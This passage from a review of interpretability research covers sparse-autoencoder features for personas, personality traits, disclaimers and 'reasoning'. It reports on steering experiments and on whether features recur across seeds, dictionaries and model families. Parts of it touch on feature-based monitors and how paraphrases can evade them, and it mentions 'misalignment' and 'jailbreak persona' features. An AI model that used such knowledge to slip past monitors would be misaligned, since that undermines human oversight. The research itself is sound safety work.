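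Steered answers stayed mostly intact only at a strength of −500, where the disclaimer rate fell from 87.5% to 72.9%. The label predicts a fall, but this one is modest and based on only eight questions, so the fluent text supports the label only weakly.

The label was also unstable. When two instances of Claude Opus 4.7 independently labelled the feature from the four texts that activated it most, both described it as introspective reflection. Neither mentioned disclaimers, although half of the texts opened with one. Under this label, it is not surprising that adding the feature makes the model more introspective. The experiment shows that the first label was incomplete, but someone who read the same texts more carefully might have predicted what happened at +500.

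Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found a cleaner example in Gemma-2-2B-it, with a feature labelled as disclaimers and comparisons with humans. Subtracting it at a strength of 200 reduced the share of answers with disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1% on three introspective questions. It also made the model speak as "we" in all 36 answers, including those that still had disclaimers, up from 5.6% before. The text was nearly as varied as unsteered text, and 32 of the 36 answers were intact. The drop in disclaimers fits the label, and the plural voice is an extra effect that the label doesn't predict.

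Two other Qwen features show why it matters to test the full range of steering strengths. For a feature about humans making art, the share of answers with philosophical vocabulary rose from 0% at −1000 to 50% without steering and 98.6% at +500, then fell to 91.7% at +1000. For a feature about metaphysical questions, the share rose from 2.8% to about 50% and then fell to 1.4%. This rise and fall resembles the disclaimer feature's, but at +1000 even the standard check flagged 88.9% of the answers as broken.

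### One feature for each personality trait

A feature for a personality trait should be active on different descriptions of that trait, not only on certain words. In *From Representations to Behaviors*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) tested this for the Big Five, the broad traits psychologists commonly use to describe personality. They studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model built on Llama.

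For each trait, a language model wrote 500 pairs of short texts. Both texts in a pair begin with the same situation, but the narrator reacts as someone high in the trait would in one text and as someone low in it would in the other. In one pair for neuroticism, the narrator is stuck in traffic before an important meeting and either despairs or stays positive. The researchers looked for features that were active on many more texts of one kind than the other:

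gap = (high-trait texts on which the feature is active) − (low-trait texts on which it is active)

They then steered the model with the candidate features and selected one per trait. Next, they rewrote all the texts with different words and sentence structures and measured the gap again. Finally, they steered the model while it gave advice in a separate set of situations. Each situation had several answer options, and the trait score is the percentage of the model's usable answers that were high-trait options.

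| Trait | Gap, original texts | Gap, paraphrases | Score, steered down | Score, unsteered | Score, steered up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 157 | 160 | 62.8% | 70.5% | 78.5% |
| Conscientiousness | 316 | 329 | 82.9% | 87.0% | 90.4% |
| Extraversion | 319 | 298 | 39.7% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| Neuroticism | 274 | 151 | 10.2% | 21.2% | 44.1% |
| Openness | 132 | 95 | 51.6% | 52.1% | 54.4% |

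The agreeableness, conscientiousness and extraversion features passed the paraphrase test well. The gap for neuroticism fell by 45%, because the feature became active on fewer high-trait texts (252 instead of 322) and more low-trait texts (101 instead of 48). Part of the original gap must have depended on the wording. Zhang and colleagues still count the neuroticism feature as robust, because they required a gap of only 80 texts. The openness feature exceeded that threshold by just 15.

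A feature can show a stable gap and still miss most texts that express the trait. The agreeableness feature was active on only 202 of the 500 original agreeable texts.

The features rank differently under steering than under paraphrasing. The neuroticism feature lost the most under paraphrasing but had the largest effect on advice, a difference of 34 percentage points between steering down and steering up. The conscientiousness feature had the largest gap on the paraphrases but moved the score by only about 8 points, perhaps partly because the unsteered score was already high. Openness barely changed. Another candidate for conscientiousness was active on 88.4% of high-trait texts and 9.6% of low-trait ones, a larger gap than the selected feature had. Yet in Zhang and colleagues' example, the model promised to stay "calm and focused" at every strength.

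Under feature steering, at least 94% of the answers stayed usable for every trait. That wasn't true of the contrast vectors that Zhang and colleagues used for comparison. Judged by trait score alone, the vector for neuroticism would have looked like the best method, because it raised the score to 92.9%, by far the largest increase in the study. But only 14.1% of the answers were still usable.

The selected features may look better than a typical feature would, because a candidate needed to shift the model's answers in a trait-like way on only one of six test questions. It was also difficult to judge which shifts were trait-like. In a check of 723 candidates, a language model accepted 286 and a panel of three psychologists accepted 138, but both accepted only 103. The advice situations are stronger evidence because they come from a separate benchmark, although the researchers tested only one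 strength in each direction.

Courtis and Hu (2026), in *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs Steering Personality via Latent Feature Interventions*, also had trouble steering openness in this model, although they used a different dictionary and steered with several features at once. Language models comparing steered and unsteered texts picked out the more conscientious one in 94% of trials, but the more open one in only 50%. Both studies may have had the same difficulty in expressing openness, or chat models may already be fairly open.

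### "Reasoning" features and the words that accompany them

Zhang and colleagues used ordinary paraphrases. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test on features that seem to represent reasoning, by searching for paraphrases that make them fail. Their question resembles the one about personas, because reasoning, like playing a pirate, comes with typical phrases.

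They worked with six open models and 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. In each combination, they chose the 100 features whose activity differed most between written-out reasoning and ordinary web text. They then inserted a few of each feature's favourite tokens into the web text, for example by adding three of them at the start. Inserting "wait" into a recipe doesn't turn it into reasoning, so a feature for reasoning should stay quiet. Ma and colleagues measured the change with Cohen's d:

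d = (mean activity with the tokens − mean activity without them) / (pooled standard deviation)

Depending on the combination, between 45% and 90% of the features became more active, including those with effects as small as d = 0.2. In the three main models, between 23% and 66% of the features showed a large effect (d of at least 0.8). The researchers tried several ways of inserting tokens and counted the strongest effect for each feature, which makes the percentages higher than a single method would.

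Ma and colleagues examined 248 of the features that passed this test more closely. They used another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to guess what each feature detects and to write texts that contained no reasoning but should activate it. They also used it to rewrite passages of reasoning so that they kept their meaning but no longer activated the feature. All 248 features failed this closer examination. Some were active on phrases such as "Let's break down", whether or not any reasoning followed, and inactive on reasoning that avoided such phrases.

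Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect this. Suppose the activations for reasoning have one part that is always the same, such as the trace of a common word, and another that varies with the way the reasoning is expressed. In a simple kind of SAE, training penalises the total size of the scores:

loss = ‖h − Wz‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

Here h is the activation, the columns of W are the dictionary's directions, z holds their scores and λ sets the penalty. If the directions are at right angles to each other and have length 1, the best solution moves every score towards zero by λ/2 and sets scores smaller than λ/2 in size to exactly zero. Suppose the constant part is 3 along one direction and the varying part is 0.3 along each of 100 others, so both have length 3. With λ = 1, the constant part keeps a score of 2.5 and the varying part disappears. Ma and colleagues prove a general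 version of this and a similar result for SAEs that keep only the largest scores. Their model assumes that the dictionary already contains the right directions, so it leaves out how real SAEs learn them.

The same could happen with a persona. A pirate's "arr" is a constant cue, while the pirate's goals and attitudes can be expressed in many ways. The word "dog" may have been a constant cue in Danilov and colleagues' rewordings. Feature #10 in GPT-4o doesn't seem to depend on a single offensive word, but it could still depend on a cue spread over a whole passage.

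Ma and colleagues set a very strict standard. Their search stopped after three counterexamples of each kind, so it shows that failures exist but not how common they are. A feature that misses a few strange paraphrases could still be a useful detector. The results also concern individual features, and a group of features might represent reasoning even if no single feature in it does.

The steering results are harder to interpret. Ma and colleagues steered Gemma-3-12B-Instruct with three features at one strength and saw no improvement on difficult science questions. With one feature, accuracy fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, well below the 25% or so expected from guessing among four options. The steered model probably often failed to give a usable answer, in which case the experiment provides little evidence about whether the feature is involved in reasoning.

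### Features that predict wrong answers

Multiple-choice questions avoid some of these difficulties, because researchers can read the model's preference directly from its scores for the answer letters. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) looked for features that predict mistakes in the 1B and 4B versions of Gemma 3, using eight datasets, three prompt formats and four answer orders.

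Features active at the end of the prompt predicted, with an average AUROC of 0.715, whether the model would answer wrongly. But a feature can predict mistakes because it tracks a difficult topic, the position of an option or the model's uncertainty. The researchers therefore removed features whose activity depended strongly on the answer letter, the prompt format, the order of the options or the subject. Of 81,304 candidates, 2,205 passed these and other filters, and the researchers steered the model with 55 of those.

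For each question, they measured the change in m, here the logit of the correct answer minus that of the strongest wrong one. When they steered at the tokens of the question or the options, the selected features changed m by an average of 0.187, ignoring the sign, compared with 0.146 for random features that were also active. The selected features corrected 0.189% of the wrong answers and the random ones 0.058%. Both differences were statistically significant, so the selected features had some influence. However, they corrected 35 answers and turned 36 correct ones wrong. When steering was applied at the last token of the prompt, the random features had the larger effect on m.

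A feature that pushes the model towards the right answer under one prompt format may push it away under another. Nourbakhsh and colleagues found no evidence that the selected features kept the same direction of effect across prompt formats and answer orders more often than random features did. The models were small, and the researchers steered with one feature at a time, so groups of features might do better. But the results suggest that steering with a feature that predicts bad behaviour may not reliably prevent it.

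### Checks for a claim about one feature

Zhang and colleagues used ordinary paraphrases to estimate how well a feature works on typical rewordings. Ma and colleagues deliberately searched for the rewordings on which a feature works worst, which matter more if a user might try to evade a monitor. Both studies reworded only the texts used to measure the feature's activity. To support a causal claim, researchers also need to reword the prompts they use for steering, as Nourbakhsh and colleagues did.

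Tests of single features also need several strengths, and more than one answer at each. When Ronge and colleagues steered Llama with a tennis feature and asked for its favourite sport, the answer changed from baseball to soccer at a strength of 1 and to tennis at 2. A feature for coffee and health produced coffee at 5 but tea at 6, and by 8 the grammar had deteriorated. With only one answer per strength, some of these changes may be due to chance. Larger samples also show irregular effects. In the multiple-choice study, the change in m grew steadily with strength for only 51.8% of the combinations of feature and prompt. Courtis and Hu scored steered text on personality and general ability, and for all five traits the score rose to a peak and then dropped sharply as the text lost coherence. The best strength differed between traits, so a strength that suits one feature may be too weak or too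 strong for another.

Steering with random directions shows how much of an effect any push of the same size would produce. Many random directions had passed Danilov and colleagues' steering test in Gemma. The pushes being compared have to be the same size, as an experiment by Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen illustrates. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, subtracting three features together broke 20.8% of answers to ordinary requests, such as one for a soup recipe, while subtracting one of them at the same nominal strength broke none. But three vectors added together make a longer vector, and when the researchers made the single feature's push equally long, it broke 12.5% of the answers. Much of the apparent difference between one feature and three therefore came from the size of the push. The direction also mattered, since random directions of that length broke no answers.

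The kind of damage can be informative too. In Qwen, subtracting a similar set of three features filled recipes and instructions with invented codes in 7 of 72 answers. Random directions that affected the activations' length similarly did this in 6 of 2,400 answers. Five other sets of three features never did, although they often damaged the text in other ways.

The last check is whether the text still makes sense, and automatic measures of this can fail badly. One common measure is the probability that the unsteered model assigns to the steered text. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that this measure favoured endless repetition over real changes of voice, because repetition is easier to predict. They searched 50 Qwen features for new changes of voice using this measure and the standard check, and the only candidate produced single words separated by commas. They then ranked the steered outputs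 by how much their vocabulary had changed, and language models instructed to be sceptical judged all of the top ten to be broken text. These included the paper's main example, the disclaimer feature at +500, which ranked second.

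## Whether the same feature is found again in another dictionary or another model

Rewording prompts and steering with random directions both test a feature within one dictionary. A second SAE trained on the same model may not contain that feature. Most persona features described so far come from a single dictionary per model, so the evidence on whether features recur comes mainly from studies of SAE features in general.

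### Two dictionaries that differ only in their starting point

SAE training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with about 32,000 features each on the sixth MLP layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model. Both SAEs processed the same text in the same order, and only the seed differed.

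The features of an SAE have no fixed order, so feature 500 in one dictionary has no connection to feature 500 in the other. Paulo and Belrose matched features with the Hungarian algorithm, which gives every feature its own partner in the other dictionary and maximises the average cosine similarity. These cosines are meaningful because both SAEs use the coordinates of the same model. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose ran the matching once with each kind of vector and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time.

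Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained on the same model shared only 42% of their features. The figure was 30% for Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,000 features. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no match in the other eight. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap.

Many features without a match have convincing descriptions. One is active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.87 out of 1 for predicting where the feature is active, but its cosine similarity with its partner was only about 0.1. A clear label such as "jailbreak persona" is therefore weak evidence that another SAE would contain the same feature. Paulo and Belrose see a dictionary as one useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of the features a model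 uses.

A low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that another SAE will find the same features either. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the amount of training data for SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and compared each one with an SAE trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, the reconstruction was almost as good, but only 2% of the features closely matched. With 50 million, 29% did. They also prove that, under certain conditions, more data will eventually lead to the same features. One condition is that the training objective has a single best set of features, which may not be true of real models.

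### Predicting which features will recur

The number of features that an SAE may use for each token has a large effect on whether the same features are found again with a different training seed. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 8,192 features on Pythia-70m, using three seeds for each setting. They called a feature stable if both of the other dictionaries contained a decoder vector whose cosine similarity with its own was at least 0.7. After a billion training tokens, about 64% of features were stable when 64 could be active for each token, 56% when 128 could, and 3.4% when 256 could.

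Most features in the last group were never active, but even among the active ones, only about 16% were stable. The model's activations have just 512 coordinates, so a description that uses 256 features is hardly sparse. The 64% isn't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 42%, because Lim and colleagues ignored the encoder vectors and let several features share a partner.

Training extra SAEs takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues tried to predict a feature's stability from a single run. Six statistics, including how often and how strongly a feature is active, together predicted stability with an AUROC of 0.869, compared with 0.610 for frequency alone. The best single predictor (0.816) was crowding, the average cosine similarity between a feature and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Features in crowded regions recurred more often, although the researchers had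 expected every run to find the isolated features and to divide up the crowded regions differently.

Matched features were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the next-best match had a correlation of 0.03 or less. This suggests that the matches were not just accidents made easier by crowded regions. The predictor worked nearly as well on larger Pythia models, and somewhat less well on GPT-2 once the researchers had rescaled the statistics.

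This method could warn researchers, with little compute, that a persona feature belongs to only one training run. OpenAI's ten misalignment features in GPT-4o have more similar directions than random features do, which by this measure would suggest that they are stable. However, the GPT-4o dictionary is about 250 times as large as the ones in this study. An AUROC of 0.869 also means that the predictor ranks an unstable feature above a stable one in about 13% of pairs, so it could easily be wrong about the particular feature a researcher is studying.

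### Different features in the same subspace

A feature can fail to recur even when the second SAE has captured the same information. Suppose the first SAE has two features, one for theatrical speech with direction (1, 0) and one for menace with direction (0, 1). The second SAE has the same two directions rotated by 45 degrees. Its features are (0.71, 0.71), which combines menace with theatricality, and (−0.71, 0.71), which is menace without theatricality. No old feature has a cosine above 0.71 with any new one, although both pairs span the same plane.

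Both pairs of features can also describe the same activations. The activation (1, 3) has scores of 1 and 3 in the first run and 2.83 and 1.41 in the second, and either set reconstructs it perfectly. But steering with the first run's menace feature would leave theatricality unchanged, while steering with either feature from the second run would change it.

A cosine of 0.71 just passes the usual threshold of 0.7, so these features would count as a match. With three perpendicular directions, a feature from one run can be at the same angle to all three features from the other. Its cosine with each is then 0.58, which is too low for a match, even though the two sets again span the same space.

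Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked for this pattern in 96 SAEs that they trained on layer 7 of GPT-2 with different seeds. They call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. About 52% of features were stable and about 10% were unstable. The main directions spanned by one run's unstable features accounted for the unstable features of other runs almost as well as for that run's own, which suggests that the unstable features occupied largely the same space even though they changed from run to run.

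Gerasimov and colleagues used an artificial dataset to show that a shared subspace is enough to cause such instability. The dataset had 80 features pointing in varied directions in a 32-dimensional space and another 20 confined to a single plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered nearly all of the 80 every time, while features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The researchers don't claim that this explains every unstable feature in a real model.

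The real subspace is also much larger than a plane. By the researchers' measure, the unstable features in GPT-2 occupy 59% to 65% of its 768 dimensions, or roughly 450 to 500. Finding that a persona feature lies somewhere in a space that large doesn't replicate it in any useful sense. A better test would check whether small groups of features, such as the villain features in each of two dictionaries, span similar subspaces. A claim about a whole group can remain true under a rotation that makes a claim about one of its members false. For instance, Nadaf removed several persona directions at once during fine-tuning, and any other set of directions spanning the same subspace would have removed exactly the same information.

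The unstable features in GPT-2 were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and their descriptions more often concerned fragments of words. Removing them also harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction much less, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. A persona feature with a strong effect on behaviour may therefore be more likely to recur than an average feature in its dictionary. But many persona features are rarely active in ordinary text, which is a reason to expect them to recur less often.

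Researchers can also choose a more stable kind of SAE. In the older type, which penalises the total size of the scores, 81% of features were stable and only 0.3% were unstable. But it explained less of the variance in the activations, about 83% compared with 89% for the TopK version.

Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing. Automatic descriptions of the features could still score well, but few features recurred across seeds. Checking whether features recur can therefore help identify meaningless features that have good description scores.

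### The effect of the dictionary on causal tests

Even when two dictionaries both have a feature for the same thing, removing it can have different effects. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies features that are active on just one word and its variants, across six models and three families of SAEs (sets of dictionaries made with a similar training recipe). It is much easier to tell whether two features represent the same word than whether they represent the same persona.

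In 178 of 208 combinations of model, dictionary and layer, removing such a feature lowered the model's score for the word significantly more than removing a comparable feature did. To check how easily the model made up for the loss, the researchers ranked all words according to the activations at the same layer. For example, they counted a word that was in 10th place before the removal as recovered if it was still in the top 20 afterwards.

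In Gemma-3-1B, Cho and colleagues recovered words for 91% of features from Google's GemmaScope dictionaries but only 68% of features from BatchTopK dictionaries. In Gemma-2-2B, the figures were much closer, at 71% and 68%. Recovery was highest for the LlamaScope dictionaries, at 96% to 98%. The researchers attribute this to how those dictionaries were made, but they tested them only on Llama 3.1 8B and a DeepSeek model based on it, so the models could be responsible instead. The comparisons within each Gemma model are better evidence that the dictionary matters.

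It is unclear what causes the difference between the two Gemma families. The researchers suspected the rule that decides which features are active, but when they changed only this rule, the difference went in the opposite direction. Other choices, such as the training text or the dictionary size, may be responsible.

The result of ablating a persona feature therefore depends partly on the dictionary. Suppose one SAE has a single feature for villains, and another splits the same information between a feature for fictional villains and one for cruel speakers. Removing one feature would remove the whole representation in the first SAE but only part of it in the second, so researchers could reach opposite conclusions about whether the model depends on a "villain feature". Danilov and colleagues' finding that removing one feature rarely changed Gemma's behaviour could also depend on their dictionary.

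### Transcoders and the neurons behind their features

A transcoder is like an SAE, but it takes the input of an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output, again using only a few features at a time. Researchers use transcoders to trace a model's computations.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that many transcoder features are close copies of neurons. They call a feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder both closely match those of the same neuron. They trained pairs of transcoders with different seeds on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B and counted the features that appeared in both.

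| Features in each transcoder | Features that recur | Recurring features that match a neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 (78%) |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 (67%) |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 (62%) |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 (48%) |

Making the dictionary about 30 times as large only slightly more than doubled the number of recurring features. About as many features recur in the largest transcoders as there are neurons in the layer, which has 20,480 if positive and negative activity are counted separately. Many of the features that did not recur had barely moved from their random starting directions during training, which helps explain why they differ between runs.

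A neuron is part of the model, so it doesn't depend on the seed of a dictionary. A researcher who finds a persona feature in a transcoder should therefore check whether a neuron does the same job. This won't always work, because transcoders sometimes separate meanings that neurons mix. When Gemma translated the Russian word for "red", three neurons with several meanings each were active, while the transcoder had features specifically for red. Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that in another type of transcoder, many recurring features don't match neurons. They didn't study SAEs on the residual stream, the source of many of the field's persona features, so those features may behave differently.

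### The same neuron in another model

Training a new dictionary doesn't change a model's neurons, but training a new model does produce different ones. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues compared five versions of GPT-2 that differed only in their random seed. For each neuron in one version, they searched the other four for the neurons whose activity correlated best with it over 100 million tokens. They then subtracted the correlation they got after randomly mixing the neurons in each layer, and called a neuron universal if the average difference was above 0.5.

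Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in the medium-sized GPT-2 (about 1.3%) were universal, compared with 4.2% in the small version. The universal neurons usually had clear meanings, such as a particular letter, a comma just before the current token or medical text. A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), found that they mostly stayed universal as training continued, and that switching them off changed the model's predictions much more than switching off all the others.

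Gurnee and colleagues kept the architecture and training data the same to make matching neurons as likely as possible. If so few neurons recur under these conditions, a neuron linked to a persona in Llama is unlikely to have an exact counterpart in Qwen. But a direction that combines many neurons can have a counterpart in another model even if none of the neurons do, so a low rate of matching neurons doesn't mean that models represent different things.

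### Comparing directions through shared prompts

Researchers can compare directions from different models only indirectly. Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, ran 300 varied prompts, called anchors, through every model. They then described each direction by its cosine similarity with each anchor's activation, giving 300 numbers that can be compared between models.

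The pirate directions of the two toy models introduced at the start have a cosine of −1 with each other. But if we use the pirate and Assistant means as anchors and skip Kim and Han's step of subtracting the average, the pirate direction in both models has a cosine of 0.67 with the pirate mean and −0.29 with the Assistant mean.

Kim and Han compared contrast vectors for ten properties, including refusal, sycophancy and toxicity. The anchor descriptions had an average cosine similarity of 0.79 among Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi, but only 0.19 between these models and Gemma 2. They also averaged the directions from several models and translated the average into a model they had left out. Steering that model with the translated refusal direction raised its refusal rate by up to 46 percentage points.

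This result supports the idea that broad directions recur in several model families. It probably overstates the agreement somewhat, because the researchers chose the layer in each model that gave the best agreement. The directions also come from prompts the models read, such as harmful and harmless requests, not from characters they played. Gemma's low figure matters for persona research, which often uses Gemma alone, because a trait direction from Gemma 2 may not have a close match elsewhere by this method, even if one from Llama does.

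### One dictionary for several models

Features differ between training seeds as well as between models, so matching separately trained SAEs across models mixes the two kinds of difference. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, avoided this by training one dictionary for four base models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but feature 500, for example, is meant to represent the same thing in all four. Training encourages this by selecting the same features for the same text in every model and by reconstructing one model's activations from another's feature scores.

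The shared dictionary reconstructed the activations nearly as well as separate SAEs did. When features were selected separately for each model, a typical feature's activity had a correlation of about 0.79 between models, 1.8 times as high as for separate SAEs matched afterwards. Because the training rewards agreement, this shows that a shared dictionary is possible, but not that each model would have produced these features by itself.

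Feature descriptions carried over between models better than the features' effects on the output did. About 17% of the features had a shared description that was very clear for at least one model, and these descriptions stayed fairly clear for the others, averaging 0.85 out of 1. But a score for each feature's effect on the output had an average correlation of only 0.48 between models. A shared "villain" feature could therefore be active on the same passages in two models and still affect their answers differently. The apparent match between GPT-4o's #10 and Gemma 3's jailbreak persona is even less certain, because those features come from separate dictionaries.

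Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, translated the activations of several models into a common space and then trained a single SAE there. On the same text, each model activated 32 features, and any two models shared about 24 of them (a Jaccard similarity of about 0.6). A model added after the SAE was trained did equally well.

However, the researchers chose only models that passed a compatibility test, in which a linear translation had to identify the matching text among 4,096 candidates more than half the time. Accuracy was at least 90% for the models that passed and at most 5% for those that failed. The high overlap therefore holds for compatible models and can't be assumed for an arbitrary pair.

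In one demonstration about the model's default identity, they took Llama's activation from halfway through the network, translated it, and had the upper half of Qwen complete a sentence about which AI model it was. The completion named Qwen. In the reverse arrangement, the completion began as Llama's usually does, with "not an AI model". The identity came from the model that supplied the upper layers, even though enough information passed between the models to continue the text. They used a single prompt and replaced only the activation at its last token, so the receiving model may have used its own activations for the earlier tokens.

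Persona effects on behaviour also transfer better between models with a common origin. Zhou and colleagues tried to predict how personas would shift one model's preferences from the shifts they had measured in another. This usually worked less well than starting from the target model's own base model. The exception was predicting Llama 3.1's shifts from Tülu's, which explained 70% of the variance. Both are chat models built on the same base model. Predicting Tülu's shifts from Llama 3.1's had no such advantage, so a shared base model doesn't guarantee that persona effects transfer in both directions.
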